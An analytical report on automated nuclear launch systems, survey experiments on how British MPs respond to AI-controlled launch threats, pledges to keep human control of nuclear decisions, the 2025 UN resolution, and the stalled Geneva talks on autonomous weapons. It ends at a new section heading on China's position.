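A threat of automated nuclear launch works only if the adversary believes that the machine exists, is switched on, and can't be stopped by its owner in time. A leader who keeps a working override can still back down, so the threat is hardly more believable than before, but giving up the override leaves no way to stop a mistake. The tactic can also succeed for only one side, because if both give up their overrides, neither can back down to avoid nuclear war.

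### The Soviet Perimeter system

The Soviet Union came closest to building such a machine with Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, which it deployed during the Cold War. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, once someone had turned it on, a network of radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors monitored Soviet territory for a nuclear explosion. If the sensors detected one, the system checked whether it still had a communications link to the Soviet leadership. If it didn't, the system treated the leaders as dead and transferred launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.

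On this account, Perimeter was only semi-autonomous because a person still made the last decision. The system determined that a nuclear attack had happened and that no one senior was left to respond. An officer in that bunker could then have refused to launch, but he would have had nobody to consult and very little information beyond the system's indication that Moscow had been destroyed.

Perimeter makes no sense as a threat, because the Soviet government kept it secret. Stanley Kubrick had already joked about this in the 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviets build a doomsday machine and don't tell anyone in time. The outside world learned of Perimeter only after the Soviet Union collapsed.

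Perimeter may have been meant to keep Soviet leaders from launching too hastily. A leader who expects to die in a surprise attack before he can order retaliation has a reason to launch at the first warning, even though it may be false. If he trusts a system like Perimeter to retaliate for him, he can wait to see whether the warning is real. This benefit doesn't require the enemy to know about the system, and keeping it secret makes it harder to sabotage.

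Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed in 2019 that the United States build its own automated nuclear launch system. They argued that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles leave so little time to respond that a first strike might succeed. They wanted the system to preserve deterrence, so the United States would have to tell its enemies about it.

### Testing the threat on British politicians

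There is no record of a government openly using an automatic launch system to coerce another country, so Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea with survey experiments in Britain. In their 2030 scenario, Russia is still led by Vladimir Putin and has invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain is obliged to help defend.

All respondents first read an ambiguous threat. In it, Putin warns NATO not to fire missiles at Russian forces in Estonia or attack them with strike aircraft, and adds that Russian radar and satellites could detect such an attack. He doesn't mention nuclear weapons, although respondents have just read that Russia has many of them.

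They then read an explicit threat from Putin that at the first sign of NATO missiles or strike aircraft, Russia will immediately launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries. In one version, he keeps control of the launch. In the other, an artificial intelligence system will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect an attack. In this version, British and American intelligence agencies also confirm that Russia has turned the system on.

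The most important sample was 117 members of parliament, surveyed in October 2024. Each of them read both explicit versions, in random order.

| MPs' average answers | Ambiguous threat | Explicit threat, human control | Explicit threat, automatic launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Reluctance to cross the line (7-point scale) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
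| Chance of a launch by mistake | not reported | 26.3% | 28.2% |

The MPs found an explicit threat somewhat more believable than an ambiguous one. Whether a computer or a person would carry out the threat made no clear difference to how believable they found it. But putting a computer in control of the launch, rather than Putin, made them about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing his line.

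Schwartz and Horowitz suggest two explanations. MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, since nobody can bargain with it, and may have wanted to avoid the worst case. Or they may have thought they could explain a retreat to voters more easily by blaming an unprecedented machine. If the second explanation is right, the advantage would shrink once such machines were no longer new.

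Members of the public reacted more strongly. In a first study of 800 people in September 2023, 35 per cent thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line after the ambiguous threat, and 56 per cent after an explicit one. Support for crossing the line fell from 54 to 45 per cent. Automation added about 12 percentage points to the average estimate of the chance of nuclear use and raised the share strongly opposed to crossing the line from 11 to 20 per cent.

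The wording of that study favoured the automated threat, because participants read that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that statement in a second study of about 1,060 people in February 2024, and again when they surveyed the MPs. The public still found the automated threat more believable, but automation no longer clearly affected their willingness to defy the threat.

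These results favour ambiguous threats over automated ones. The MPs put the chance that Putin would use nuclear weapons at 34 per cent before he had mentioned them. An explicit threat that put a computer in control of the launch raised that by only about five percentage points. Explicit threats also provoked a stronger public reaction than the ambiguous one. People saw Russia as more dangerous, were more willing to raise defence spending significantly, and were less keen on nuclear disarmament. If Russia got its way over Estonia by making explicit threats, it might face a better-armed NATO a few years later.

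The comparison between ambiguous and explicit threats is weakened because everyone read the ambiguous one first. Some people may have changed their answers because the researchers asked them again, while others may have stuck to their first answers to seem consistent. The sample of MPs is also small, and MPs answering a survey don't have allies asking them for help, as they might in a real crisis.

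A more serious limit is that respondents were told that intelligence agencies had confirmed the automatic system was on, which would be the hardest thing to establish in practice. A driver playing chicken can wave the steering wheel out of the window, but a government can't easily prove that it has put software in charge of its missiles, or that it hasn't kept a hidden override. Schwartz and Horowitz accept that doubt about this could weaken the threat, and they leave it for later research. They also suggest that governments facing nuclear threats could publicly commit in advance to ignoring them, which would mean both sides had restricted their own choices.

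### The risk of launching by mistake

The MPs' answers allow a rough estimate of what automation would do to the overall danger. Let *a* be the chance that NATO crosses the line, *r* the chance of nuclear use if it does, and *e* the chance of a mistaken launch if it doesn't. The chance of nuclear use is then

*a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × *e*.

If *a*, the chance that NATO defies the threat, is 50 per cent when Putin controls the launch, and the 9-point fall in support carries over directly into policy, then *a* is 41 per cent when a computer controls it. With the MPs' averages for *r* and *e*, the chance of nuclear use is 0.50 × 0.385 + 0.50 × 0.263, or 32.4 per cent, under human control, and 0.41 × 0.391 + 0.59 × 0.282, or 32.7 per cent, under automatic launch. NATO defies the automatic threat less often, but the extra mistakes cancel out the benefit.

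The two totals are too close to favour either system, especially since the MPs' accident estimates did not differ significantly between them. The public was much more worried. In the first study, automation raised people's estimate of the chance of a mistaken launch by about 13 points. It also raised *r* by about 12, so *a* would have to fall very far for automation to make nuclear war less likely.

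All of these are guesses about a machine nobody has seen, and actual warning systems have a poor record. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American nuclear attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a computer error and did not pass the warning up the chain of command. If a launch system had been connected directly to that warning system, no person would have been there to question the report.

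Perimeter, as Schwartz and Horowitz describe it, would not have reacted to the same false alarm, because it waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and a loss of contact with the leadership. Putin's hypothetical system is far easier to set off because it has to respond to conventional missiles and aircraft, and NATO flies aircraft near Estonia in peacetime. A system meant to win a territorial dispute can't wait for overwhelming evidence, as one meant only to avenge a country's destruction can. It has to react to much smaller events, which are easier to mistake for something else.

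Better software would help with some of this, but there is little data on real nuclear wars with which to train it. The Soviet computer program VRYAN, built to assess the risk of an American first strike, shows the danger of poor data. Its operators gave it mainly information that fitted their existing fears, and its results contributed to a Soviet nuclear alert during a NATO exercise in November 1983.

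Enemies might also deliberately interfere with the system. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a series of war games in which many players who found a cyber weakness in their opponent's nuclear command system chose to exploit it. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups able to exploit such a weakness launched a nuclear attack.

The risk of a mistaken launch also grows the longer the system stays on. A 1 per cent chance each year comes to nearly 10 per cent over a decade. A leader might keep the total risk much smaller by turning the system on only for two weeks in a crisis, but that is also when radars are busiest and aircraft are most likely to stray.

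For a country that can already retaliate after any attack, the risks of automating nuclear launch outweigh the benefits. It would gain a modest advantage over politicians who, on average, found a human threat just as believable, and it would accept some chance of starting a nuclear war that nobody wanted. Schwartz and Horowitz don't recommend automation based on their results, and they think its appeal is limited. The case for automation is stronger for a country that fears losing its leaders in the first hour of a war. North Korea's law on its nuclear forces, adopted in September 2022, provides for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers its command and control system. The law doesn't specify whether a computer or an officer with standing orders would carry out the strike.

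### Promises to keep a human in control

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for decisions on nuclear use. The United States, Britain and France made a similar commitment together that year. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution on AI in nuclear command and control, quotes the British and French policy of keeping human control and involvement "for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". It also quotes Biden and Xi's statement of 16 November 2024, which affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

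The British and French wording is broader than the American and Chinese statement because it covers actions that inform a decision as well as the decision itself. In Perimeter, an officer in a bunker made the final choice, so the system arguably complied with Biden and Xi's statement. It would be harder to reconcile with the British and French wording, because machines alone established that an attack had taken place, though a lawyer could argue that the officer's presence counted as "involvement". Only a system in which the computer launches by itself, like the one in the experiment, clearly violates both.

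Automated nuclear launch is probably the easiest military use of AI for a major power to renounce. Presidents and party leaders don't want to hand their most important decision to a machine, so they are giving up something they would not have adopted anyway. In the arms-race game, a country holds back whatever its rival does if arming would harm it more than being the only one unarmed. Automated launch meets that condition for a country with a secure arsenal. If Russia automated its launch decisions, the United States would be in greater danger from a Russian mistake, but automating its own would only add the danger of an American one.

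The promise also barely weakens deterrence. The missiles stay in place, and an enemy still has to fear that a person will fire them. An American president who has promised to make the launch decision personally can still refuse to say whether a chemical attack would bring a nuclear response.

Nobody can easily check whether a government is keeping such a promise, and Costlow's study of no-first-use pledges found that rivals never fully believed them. This pledge is easier to believe because breaking it would usually be against the interests of the state that made it. For the same reason, it may not change much. If Beijing already assumed that no American president would let a computer start a nuclear war, Biden's statement gave it little new information.

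### What the promises leave open

A government that renounces automated nuclear launch can still use AI to detect missiles, assess an enemy's intentions and recommend a response to its leader. Some of these uses could make nuclear war less likely. A more accurate warning system would produce fewer false alarms and might give leaders more time to think. AI can also search for weaknesses in a country's own command system before an enemy finds them.

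Experts at a forum in New York warned that leaders whose armed forces rely on AI might instead have to decide faster in a crisis and so miss chances to calm it, according to Karim (2026), in *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*. AI could either lengthen or shorten the time leaders have to decide. Faster analysis gives a president more time to consider it, unless the enemy is also moving faster or advisers expect an answer as soon as the analysis is finished.

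Automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer too readily, is a problem even when the computer is accurate. Suppose that each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a real nuclear attack, which the warning system always detects, and a 1 in 100 chance of a false alarm. About ten alarms in eleven are false, and an officer like Petrov is right to doubt them. If AI cuts the chance of a false alarm to 1 in 1,000, half of all alarms are still false. But officers who have seen the new system perform well for years may no longer expect it to be wrong.

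In that situation a president would formally control the decision but rely on the machine for nearly everything that went into it. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, published by RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, adds that a model's recommendations can look more objective than a human adviser's, which makes them harder to question under pressure. The Biden–Xi statement doesn't address any of this. The British and French statement might, depending on what counts as "critical" and how much human involvement is enough.

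### The United Nations vote of 2025

Mexico tried to extend the principle in 2025 with a draft resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications, the General Assembly's first attempt to deal with the subject. The Assembly's First Committee, where all member states debate disarmament before the full Assembly votes, approved the draft by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

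The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so none of the nine nuclear-armed states voted in favour.

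Three of the nine opponents, the United States, Britain and France, had already promised human control. According to RSIS, they said that they could not support a text that omitted the potential benefits of AI for nuclear command systems. China gave a similar reason for abstaining. The objection has some basis, since the UN General Assembly acknowledged that AI might help to verify disarmament but mentioned no benefits for warning or communications. Australia, which voted in favour, also wanted the text to say more about the opportunities, and Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between opportunities and risks.

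The scope of the text may have mattered more to the three Western powers than its tone. They had promised to keep people in control of decisions on nuclear use and the actions critical to those decisions. The Assembly demanded human control and oversight of command, control and communications systems, which include much equipment far removed from any launch decision. It also urged nuclear-armed states to publish doctrines stating that such systems would not start decisions on nuclear use by themselves, to put the principle into practice, and to tell other governments voluntarily how they were doing so. The resolution was not binding, but a government that had voted for it would have found it harder to withhold those details later.

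Britain and France seem to have objected mainly to this set of nuclear rules. On the same day, the Assembly adopted a broader resolution on AI in the military domain by 167 votes to 5, and neither country voted against it or abstained. The United States had a general objection to international rules on AI. It voted against both texts, and its delegation said that the broader one risked leading to a system of "centralized control over a critical technology".

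Russia gave a fuller explanation in the debate on 30 October, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). Its delegate said that states should not separate AI from the wider question of strategic stability, and that nuclear-armed states should be the main participants in any discussion. He also called the resolution premature, arguing that governments had not agreed on what artificial intelligence or human control meant, so any commitment would be speculative and open to different interpretations.

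Russia is right about the definitions, as the example of Perimeter shows. Switzerland voted in favour but made a related complaint, that the text did not address what human control requires for nuclear weapons specifically. Russia's conclusion is harder to accept, because governments do not need to settle what counts as artificial intelligence before agreeing that no computer may launch a nuclear weapon by itself. The rule would apply equally to a simple timer. By insisting on a wider negotiation, Russia can also withhold an easy promise until it gets something in return.

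According to RSIS, Pakistan instead complained that the text overlooked nuclear risks from AI outside command systems, and differences in how nuclear-armed states run those systems and what they disclose about them. A country with a small arsenal and a stronger neighbour may have good reason to keep its arrangements secret, because an enemy could use knowledge of how orders reach the missiles to choose what to attack.

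Mexico had softened the draft during months of consultations. Egypt supported the result but regretted how much less ambitious it had become. Egypt's delegate complained, in the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), that the nuclear powers "still elected to turn their back". The compromises won no votes from the states that would have to carry out the policy, though they may have won over some other governments.

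### Washington, Beijing and the ban-treaty states

The resolution put the subject on the Assembly's agenda again for 2026. On 4 December 2026, at the end of the first review conference of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, the 75 countries that have joined the treaty called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control and warned against bringing AI into nuclear command systems (Lederer, 2026, *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use*). All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, so the appeal put outside pressure on them but gave them no information about each other's intentions.

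The Trump administration's vote against Mexico's resolution did not withdraw the American promise of human control. But that promise appeared in a review by the previous administration, and the current one has not written its own, so it is unclear how much weight officials now give the promise. At the First Committee in November 2025, the American delegate showed little interest in new declarations on nuclear weapons. According to the United Nations transcript, the delegate said the obstacle to disarmament was the failure of China and Russia to engage in meaningful arms control, not "a shortage of conferences, working groups, or joint statements".

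By abstaining, China avoided either contradicting or extending the 2024 statement, so its commitment still covers only the final decision. The statement does not address whether AI may alert China's leaders that an attack is under way, which is what an American planner would most want to know.

The United States and China could make their existing promises more specific without revealing much. Each could declare, for example, that it would never launch on a computer's warning alone, and that a person must first confirm the attack from a second, independent source. A rival could not verify this promise either, but would know what it ruled out. Each country would give up more than it does under the existing promises, because a country that fears losing its missiles in a first strike may want the freedom to act on a single warning.

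## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons and why major powers resist a treaty

Governments find it harder to give up drones that find and attack targets by themselves than to promise human control of nuclear launches, because many armies want such drones, while presidents have no wish to let a computer decide on a launch. Diplomats in Geneva have discussed limits on autonomous weapons for more than a decade. In November 2026 most of them wanted to start negotiating a treaty, but Russia, with help from the United States, prevented it. The military powers' stated reasons for resisting differ from the one analysts often suspect, which is that they want to keep their rivals guessing.

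### How the talks work

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that opened for signature in 1981. Its detailed rules are in five protocols, on weapons such as mines, incendiary bombs and blinding lasers, and countries choose which protocols to join. The 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol. They hold a review conference every five years and give difficult subjects to groups of government experts in between. The 2021 conference made no progress on autonomous weapons, and a campaigner quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* accused the United States and Russia of using the consensus rule to hold the majority hostage. In 2023 the parties told their expert group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging what kind of instrument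 it would be, so the experts could draft text suitable for a treaty without committing the parties to one.

The group met for 30 days over three years. On 3 September 2026 its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented a revised draft. According to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he had dropped one paragraph because some delegations would not accept the word "shall", which implies a treaty, while "should" might weaken obligations that states already had. Switzerland and Austria called the remaining text a minimum.

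According to Human Rights Watch (2026), the final version left out references to the design and development of the weapons, to ethics, and to whether the weapons are predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable, after states including Russia and the United States insisted on removing them. The text also narrowed its references from international law as a whole to international humanitarian law, the law on how wars may be fought. The experts adopted the text by consensus early on 5 September. It still described what an autonomous weapon is, required human judgment and control, and covered risk reduction and accountability. Human Rights Watch thought this was enough to begin negotiations.

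### The review conference of 16 to 21 November

Russia held up the conference on its first day by blocking the agenda in a dispute over the rights of observers such as campaign groups (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026). It had raised the same issue in September, when its delegate said observers could take part only if they made no accusations against member states.

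At the conference, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to finish negotiating within a year. In a video message, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*).

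Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the wording as it changed. (Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty.)

| When | What states would do | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate by 2028 | A legally binding protocol |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate", still in dispute | A protocol, or an "instrument or instruments" |
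| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol" that would mostly specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate | A protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", then one with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus" | An instrument, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
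| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus" | An instrument |

The changes on Thursday and Friday first weakened the protocol's content. It would now mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing rules and add new ones only "where necessary". During Friday night, the treaty's supporters also gave up its legal status in the hope of winning over Russia and the United States. By 2:00 a.m. they were asking only for permission to negotiate an agreement that might or might not be binding. Russia reportedly still objected to the word "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", the phrase Guterres had used. The conference dropped both and finished just before 5:00 a.m., according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report.

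Delegates said informally that the head of the Russian delegation had claimed to have no authority from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. This may have been true, but it also gave him a strong bargaining position. If he could not make concessions, the other delegations had to give way or go home with nothing, and the expert group's mandate was due to expire at the end of the year.

### How much the final mandate is worth

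The parties now have until 2028 to develop an instrument. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called this a "significant achievement" but also spoke of a glass "half full or half empty", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Campaigners mostly viewed the outcome negatively.

The change of verb matters less than the dispute over it suggests, because the Geneva mandate names only an "instrument" and any party can still refuse to let it become a protocol. In 2019 the General Assembly, at Russia's urging, set up a committee to "elaborate" a cybercrime treaty, and it adopted a binding one five years later, but that committee's mandate specified a convention.

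Løvold says that Russia and the United States got what they had sought, which slightly overstates the American result. In a working paper of 4 November, quoted in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026), the United States had proposed five more years of expert work on an instrument that would definitely be non-binding. It got two years, and the question of whether the instrument would be binding was left open. Nobody outside the room can tell whether it would have accepted the 2:00 text, because Russia refused first. A consensus rule is convenient for every reluctant state because once one refuses, the others don't have to reveal what they would have done.

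The majority could start negotiations without Russia's agreement. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, points out that Article 8 of the convention requires the UN to convene a negotiating conference if 65 or more parties agree to one. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, counted more than 70 states in favour of negotiations by the end of the expert group's March session, up from just over 40 at the start of that week. Some of them may not be parties to the convention, but the number is close to what Article 8 requires. States could also negotiate through the General Assembly, where a majority is enough. Either route might produce a stronger text, but it would not bind a country that refused to join.

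### The General Assembly and the summit in Spain

The General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, by 152 votes to 4 with 11 abstentions. Russia and India voted against it, China and Israel abstained, and the United States voted in favour. In the autumn of 2026, 163 states voted for another resolution (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*).

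These votes overstate the support for a treaty. The resolutions are not binding, and a government can vote for one because it thinks the subject deserves attention, as the United States presumably did in 2023. By the campaign's own count, which Edwards cites, 130 countries want a legally binding instrument and about a dozen oppose one. That is still a large majority, but many of the 130 could not build these weapons soon, so they would give up little by renouncing them. The campaign's better evidence is that some states calling for negotiations have declared a military interest in autonomous weapons.

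In February 2026, China, Israel, Russia and the United States refused to sign a declaration on military AI in Spain. The declaration was not a treaty, so objections to binding law cannot fully explain their refusal. The refusal is most awkward for the United States, which says it prefers non-binding rules and proposed its own non-binding declaration, based on Pentagon policies, at an earlier summit in The Hague in 2023. The present administration dislikes international rules on AI more generally, which may be why it did not sign in Spain. But if it rejects other countries' voluntary rules as well as treaties, the non-binding alternative it offers in Geneva looks less attractive.

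### Whether existing law is enough

Russia and the United States say that humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons. That law requires commanders to distinguish soldiers from civilians, to avoid civilian harm that would be excessive for the military gain, and to take precautions before attacking. In a paper for the expert group, the United States (2017) called it "a robust and coherent system of regulation". In a November 2026 paper, the United States added that nobody has established that autonomous weapons are inherently indiscriminate or excessively injurious. This argument suits the CCW, which exists to restrict weapons of those two kinds. Russia told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that it saw no "convincing arguments" for preventive limits, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another automatic transcript.

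Hardly any supporters of a treaty deny that the law applies. Cuba told the same meeting that the law applies fully but does not ensure meaningful human control. Austria warned of a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations". In *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) adds the practical objection that the people who use these weapons will probably not know who or what the weapons will strike.

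Suppose a commander sends drones over a district for six hours with orders to attack anything that looks like a rocket launcher. The law requires the commander to weigh the expected civilian harm against the military gain, but the commander doesn't know which vehicles the software will select or who will be near them hours later. One government could say that this makes the attack illegal under existing law, while another could say that a good estimate of the error rate is enough. Both would be applying the same law in good faith, and neither could easily show that the other was wrong.

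States have added specific rules to general ones before. The law already forbade weapons that cause unnecessary suffering when the CCW's parties banned blinding lasers in 1995, before they were widely used. Russia and the United States both later joined the ban, so neither can object in principle to a preventive ban on a weapon that existing law already covers. They need to explain why autonomous weapons are different. The real difference may be that blinding lasers were a narrow class of weapon that few armies wanted.

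The United States has a better argument against making the new rules binding. It says states can agree on non-binding rules faster and update them as the technology changes, while a treaty would create separate legal regimes for states that ratify it and states that don't. Allies who fight together under different rules have trouble sharing weapons and plans. But states can write rules about what people do instead of about the technology. A requirement that a person be able to call off an attack would mean much the same in 2040 as it does now. Governments can also drop voluntary rules as soon as they become burdensome.

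### Disputed definitions

According to Breaking Defense (2023), a State Department spokesman said that year that it was "not the right time" to begin negotiating a treaty, because states still had basic disagreements. In a 2024 submission to the UN secretary-general, the United States said these disagreements included which weapons the talks were about. It had argued in 2017 that the experts could proceed without a working definition.

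Diplomats can discuss autonomous weapons without agreeing on a definition, but a treaty banning them would need one. If the definition covered every machine able to attack without a further human decision, the ban might include the guns that ships have used for decades to defend against incoming missiles. The ban would cover almost nothing if it applied only to machines that no human could ever switch off.

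This objection became much weaker in September 2026. The experts' report contains a description of autonomous weapons that all the parties accepted, including Russia and the United States. In the general debate, India's ambassador called it the first agreed working characterisation and an important accomplishment, according to the United Nations transcript. Negotiators usually settle the finer points of a definition during negotiations, so refusing to start without a finished definition makes one harder to reach.

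Human control remains in dispute. Russia says that human control is important but that states should decide its "forms and methods" for themselves. It can therefore accept the principle in public without telling a rival how much control its officers have.

### Military advantage and precision

ABC News attributes the resistance of Russia and the United States to their wish for more freedom to develop advanced weapons. The two governments give more humanitarian reasons. Russia said in September that autonomous weapons had big advantages and could reduce harm. The United States argued in a November paper that autonomous functions, used appropriately, can help armed forces obey the law and "reduce the risks to civilians" compared with weapons that lack them. It concluded that hampering responsible innovation would go against the convention's purposes.

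This argument has some merit. A missile that recognises a school bus and turns away is better than one that can't, and software does not shoot out of panic or revenge. But Human Rights Watch has warned that autonomous weapons could also misidentify targets, discriminate against vulnerable groups and leave nobody accountable when an attack goes wrong. Whether the benefits outweigh these risks depends on the weapon, the place and the quality of the testing. A system that shoots down rockets over the sea is less likely to confuse civilians with its targets than one that targets fighters in a city, where there are thousands of civilians and some of the fighters will be dressed like them.

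Even real gains in precision might not reduce total harm. If autonomy halved civilian deaths per strike but made strikes so cheap that an army carried out three times as many, total civilian deaths would rise by half.

The precision argument also doesn't justify rejecting a treaty altogether, because most supporters of a treaty want to prohibit only some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. In September India, which opposes a treaty, described this as the "two-tier approach" of the experts' report. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants to prohibit weapons that target people and those whose effects humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control. Precision is a good reason to keep missile defences, and perhaps some anti-tank weapons, out of the prohibited tier, but it hardly justifies permitting weapons whose users can't predict what they will hit.

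### Fear of cheating

The United States also worried, according to Breaking Defense's 2023 summary, that a treaty would hamper useful and even life-saving technology in "those countries that actually comply". Israel and India came close to this argument in the September debate but did not state it. Israel's delegate spoke of "rogue states" and terrorist proxies that abuse international law. India's delegate said that countries "inhabit differing security realities" and, on landmines, defended the needs of states with long borders.

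Recent experience with landmines supports the states that resist a treaty on autonomous weapons. More than 160 countries have joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, but Russia, the United States, China, India and Israel never did. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland all decided to leave it because they feared a Russian attack and did not want to be without a weapon that Russia uses freely. If Russia stayed out of a ban on autonomous weapons, the same countries would face the same pressure. Their departure also shows that joining a treaty need not be permanent, since a government that regrets joining can give notice and withdraw.

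None of the four governments mentioned verification in the September debate, although analysts often name it as the main obstacle to a treaty. Limits on software are hard to check, but the CCW's protocols have never depended on inspectors. Like most of the laws of war, they govern what armies do, and evidence of violations comes afterwards from wreckage, witnesses, captured equipment and records. Investigators could sometimes recover enough of a drone's software to learn whether anyone had approved its last attack, but they would often fail, and a guilty army could blame a malfunction.

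Whether this is good enough depends on what a cheater gains. When the Soviet Union secretly broke the ban on biological weapons, the United States lost little by having none of its own. But an army that kept its promise to have a person approve each shot might be fatally slow against one that broke it. On this point the opponents of a treaty have the stronger case, at least for weapons that fight other machines. Their case is weaker for weapons aimed at people, because an army without them can still jam and shoot down the enemy's drones.

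The fear of being caught without the weapons is also hard to reconcile with what happened in 2026. Russia and the United States had removed design and development from the experts' text. A treaty based on that text would have restricted how armies use autonomous weapons but let them research, build and store the weapons without limit. A country worried about cheating could have signed it and kept a stockpile. Russia still refused to negotiate. It may have expected other states to try to restore the missing paragraphs, and they might well have done so, since the chair had said in September that the paragraph he dropped could return in future negotiations.

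### What the war in Ukraine adds

Both sides of the treaty debate draw their most vivid evidence from the war in Ukraine. Each army there jams the radio links that the other's pilots use to steer their drones. A drone that loses its signal is useless unless it can finish the attack by itself, so each army has a strong incentive to add software that lets it do so. A treaty that required a person to approve the strike at the last moment would prevent drones from doing this when their signal is jammed.

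Neither Russia nor the United States cited Ukraine in September to justify its position. Russia referred only generally to the "ever-changing conditions of military operations" and praised the CCW for adapting to them, even though it refuses to let the convention adapt to autonomous weapons. The American paper cites "State practice in using autonomy", which presumably includes recent wars. Deen reports, however, that the spread of autonomous weapons in Ukraine and other conflicts prompted the latest calls for a treaty. The ICRC (2026) urged states to begin negotiating at the review conference, arguing that the risks of waiting were too great.

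The military argument from Ukraine is sound, but it counts only against requiring a human to control the weapon until it strikes. A pilot who picks out a tank on a screen and then loses the signal has already chosen the target, and the software only completes the attack. A treaty could allow that and still forbid sending a drone to look for people to kill in a town that nobody is watching. But each year of fighting makes this distinction harder to write into law, because armies train with the weapons, factories depend on the orders, and generals can point to lives the machines have saved on their own side. Activists cited by ABC News say armed drones have struck independently in only a few instances so far. If that is right, there is still some time to agree on rules before the practice becomes normal.

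### Does anyone defend ambiguity as a deterrent?

No delegation seems to have explicitly argued that leaving rivals unsure about autonomous weapons helps to deter an attack. Russia, the United States, India, Israel and China all spoke in the September debate, and none of them made this argument. Their stated reasons for resisting a treaty, such as the adequacy of existing law or the benefits of precision, would apply equally if every government knew exactly what weapons the others had.

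This silence is only moderate evidence about their motives. Governments are unlikely to say at a conference on humanitarian law that they want to frighten their neighbours. But they sometimes say such things openly elsewhere. In 1998, William Cohen said that uncertainty about American nuclear retaliation made the country safer. If American or Russian officials thought the same about autonomous weapons, one of them would probably have said so by now.

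Their actions are more informative. A state that only wants freedom to build weapons can describe them and even announce limits on them, as long as it can change its mind later. But for a state that wants to deter through uncertainty, any clear statement, even a nonbinding one, weakens the deterrent.

By this test the United States mostly wants freedom. It proposed written, non-binding rules, and the United States (2020) asked the expert group to clarify the law by considering how armed forces have actually used autonomous functions. A government that relied on secrecy would be unlikely to invite that discussion. The main evidence against this reading is its refusal to sign the declaration in Spain, but its hostility to international rules on AI explains that refusal at least as well as a desire for secrecy does.

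Russia's motives are harder to determine. It praises autonomous weapons in public, which suggests that it wants to build them and is willing to be open about it. But it also resisted the words "prohibitions and restrictions" even when the text no longer said whether they would be binding, and it wants each state to define human control for itself. Those positions both protect its freedom and keep its rivals uncertain, so they can't show which it values more.

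India's statements are consistent with a wish to keep its freedom of action. It welcomed the experts' description of the weapons and their two-tier approach, and asked mainly that any instrument be based on common ground. Nothing in Israel's September speech confirms that it is being deliberately ambiguous, although its nuclear policy makes it the obvious country to suspect. Its delegate insisted only that the experts' report did not prejudge the legal nature of its recommendations, a position any opponent of a treaty would take.

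Whether a government resists a treaty to keep its freedom to build or to keep its rivals uncertain, a worried neighbour may arm, because it still doesn't know what it will face. The motive matters more to a diplomat deciding what to offer. A government that wants freedom to build might accept a treaty it could leave on a year's notice, or a ban on weapons it has no plans for. China's support for a narrowly defined ban may be an example of the latter. A government that depends on uncertainty would have reason to refuse both.

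## China's support for a narrowly defined ban

Unlike Russia and the United States, China has said at the Geneva talks that it supports a binding ban on some autonomous weapons. But its diplomats define those weapons so narrowly that the ban would cover almost nothing an army is likely to want, so China has declared restraint in principle without much limiting what it can develop.

### From a protocol to two classes of weapon

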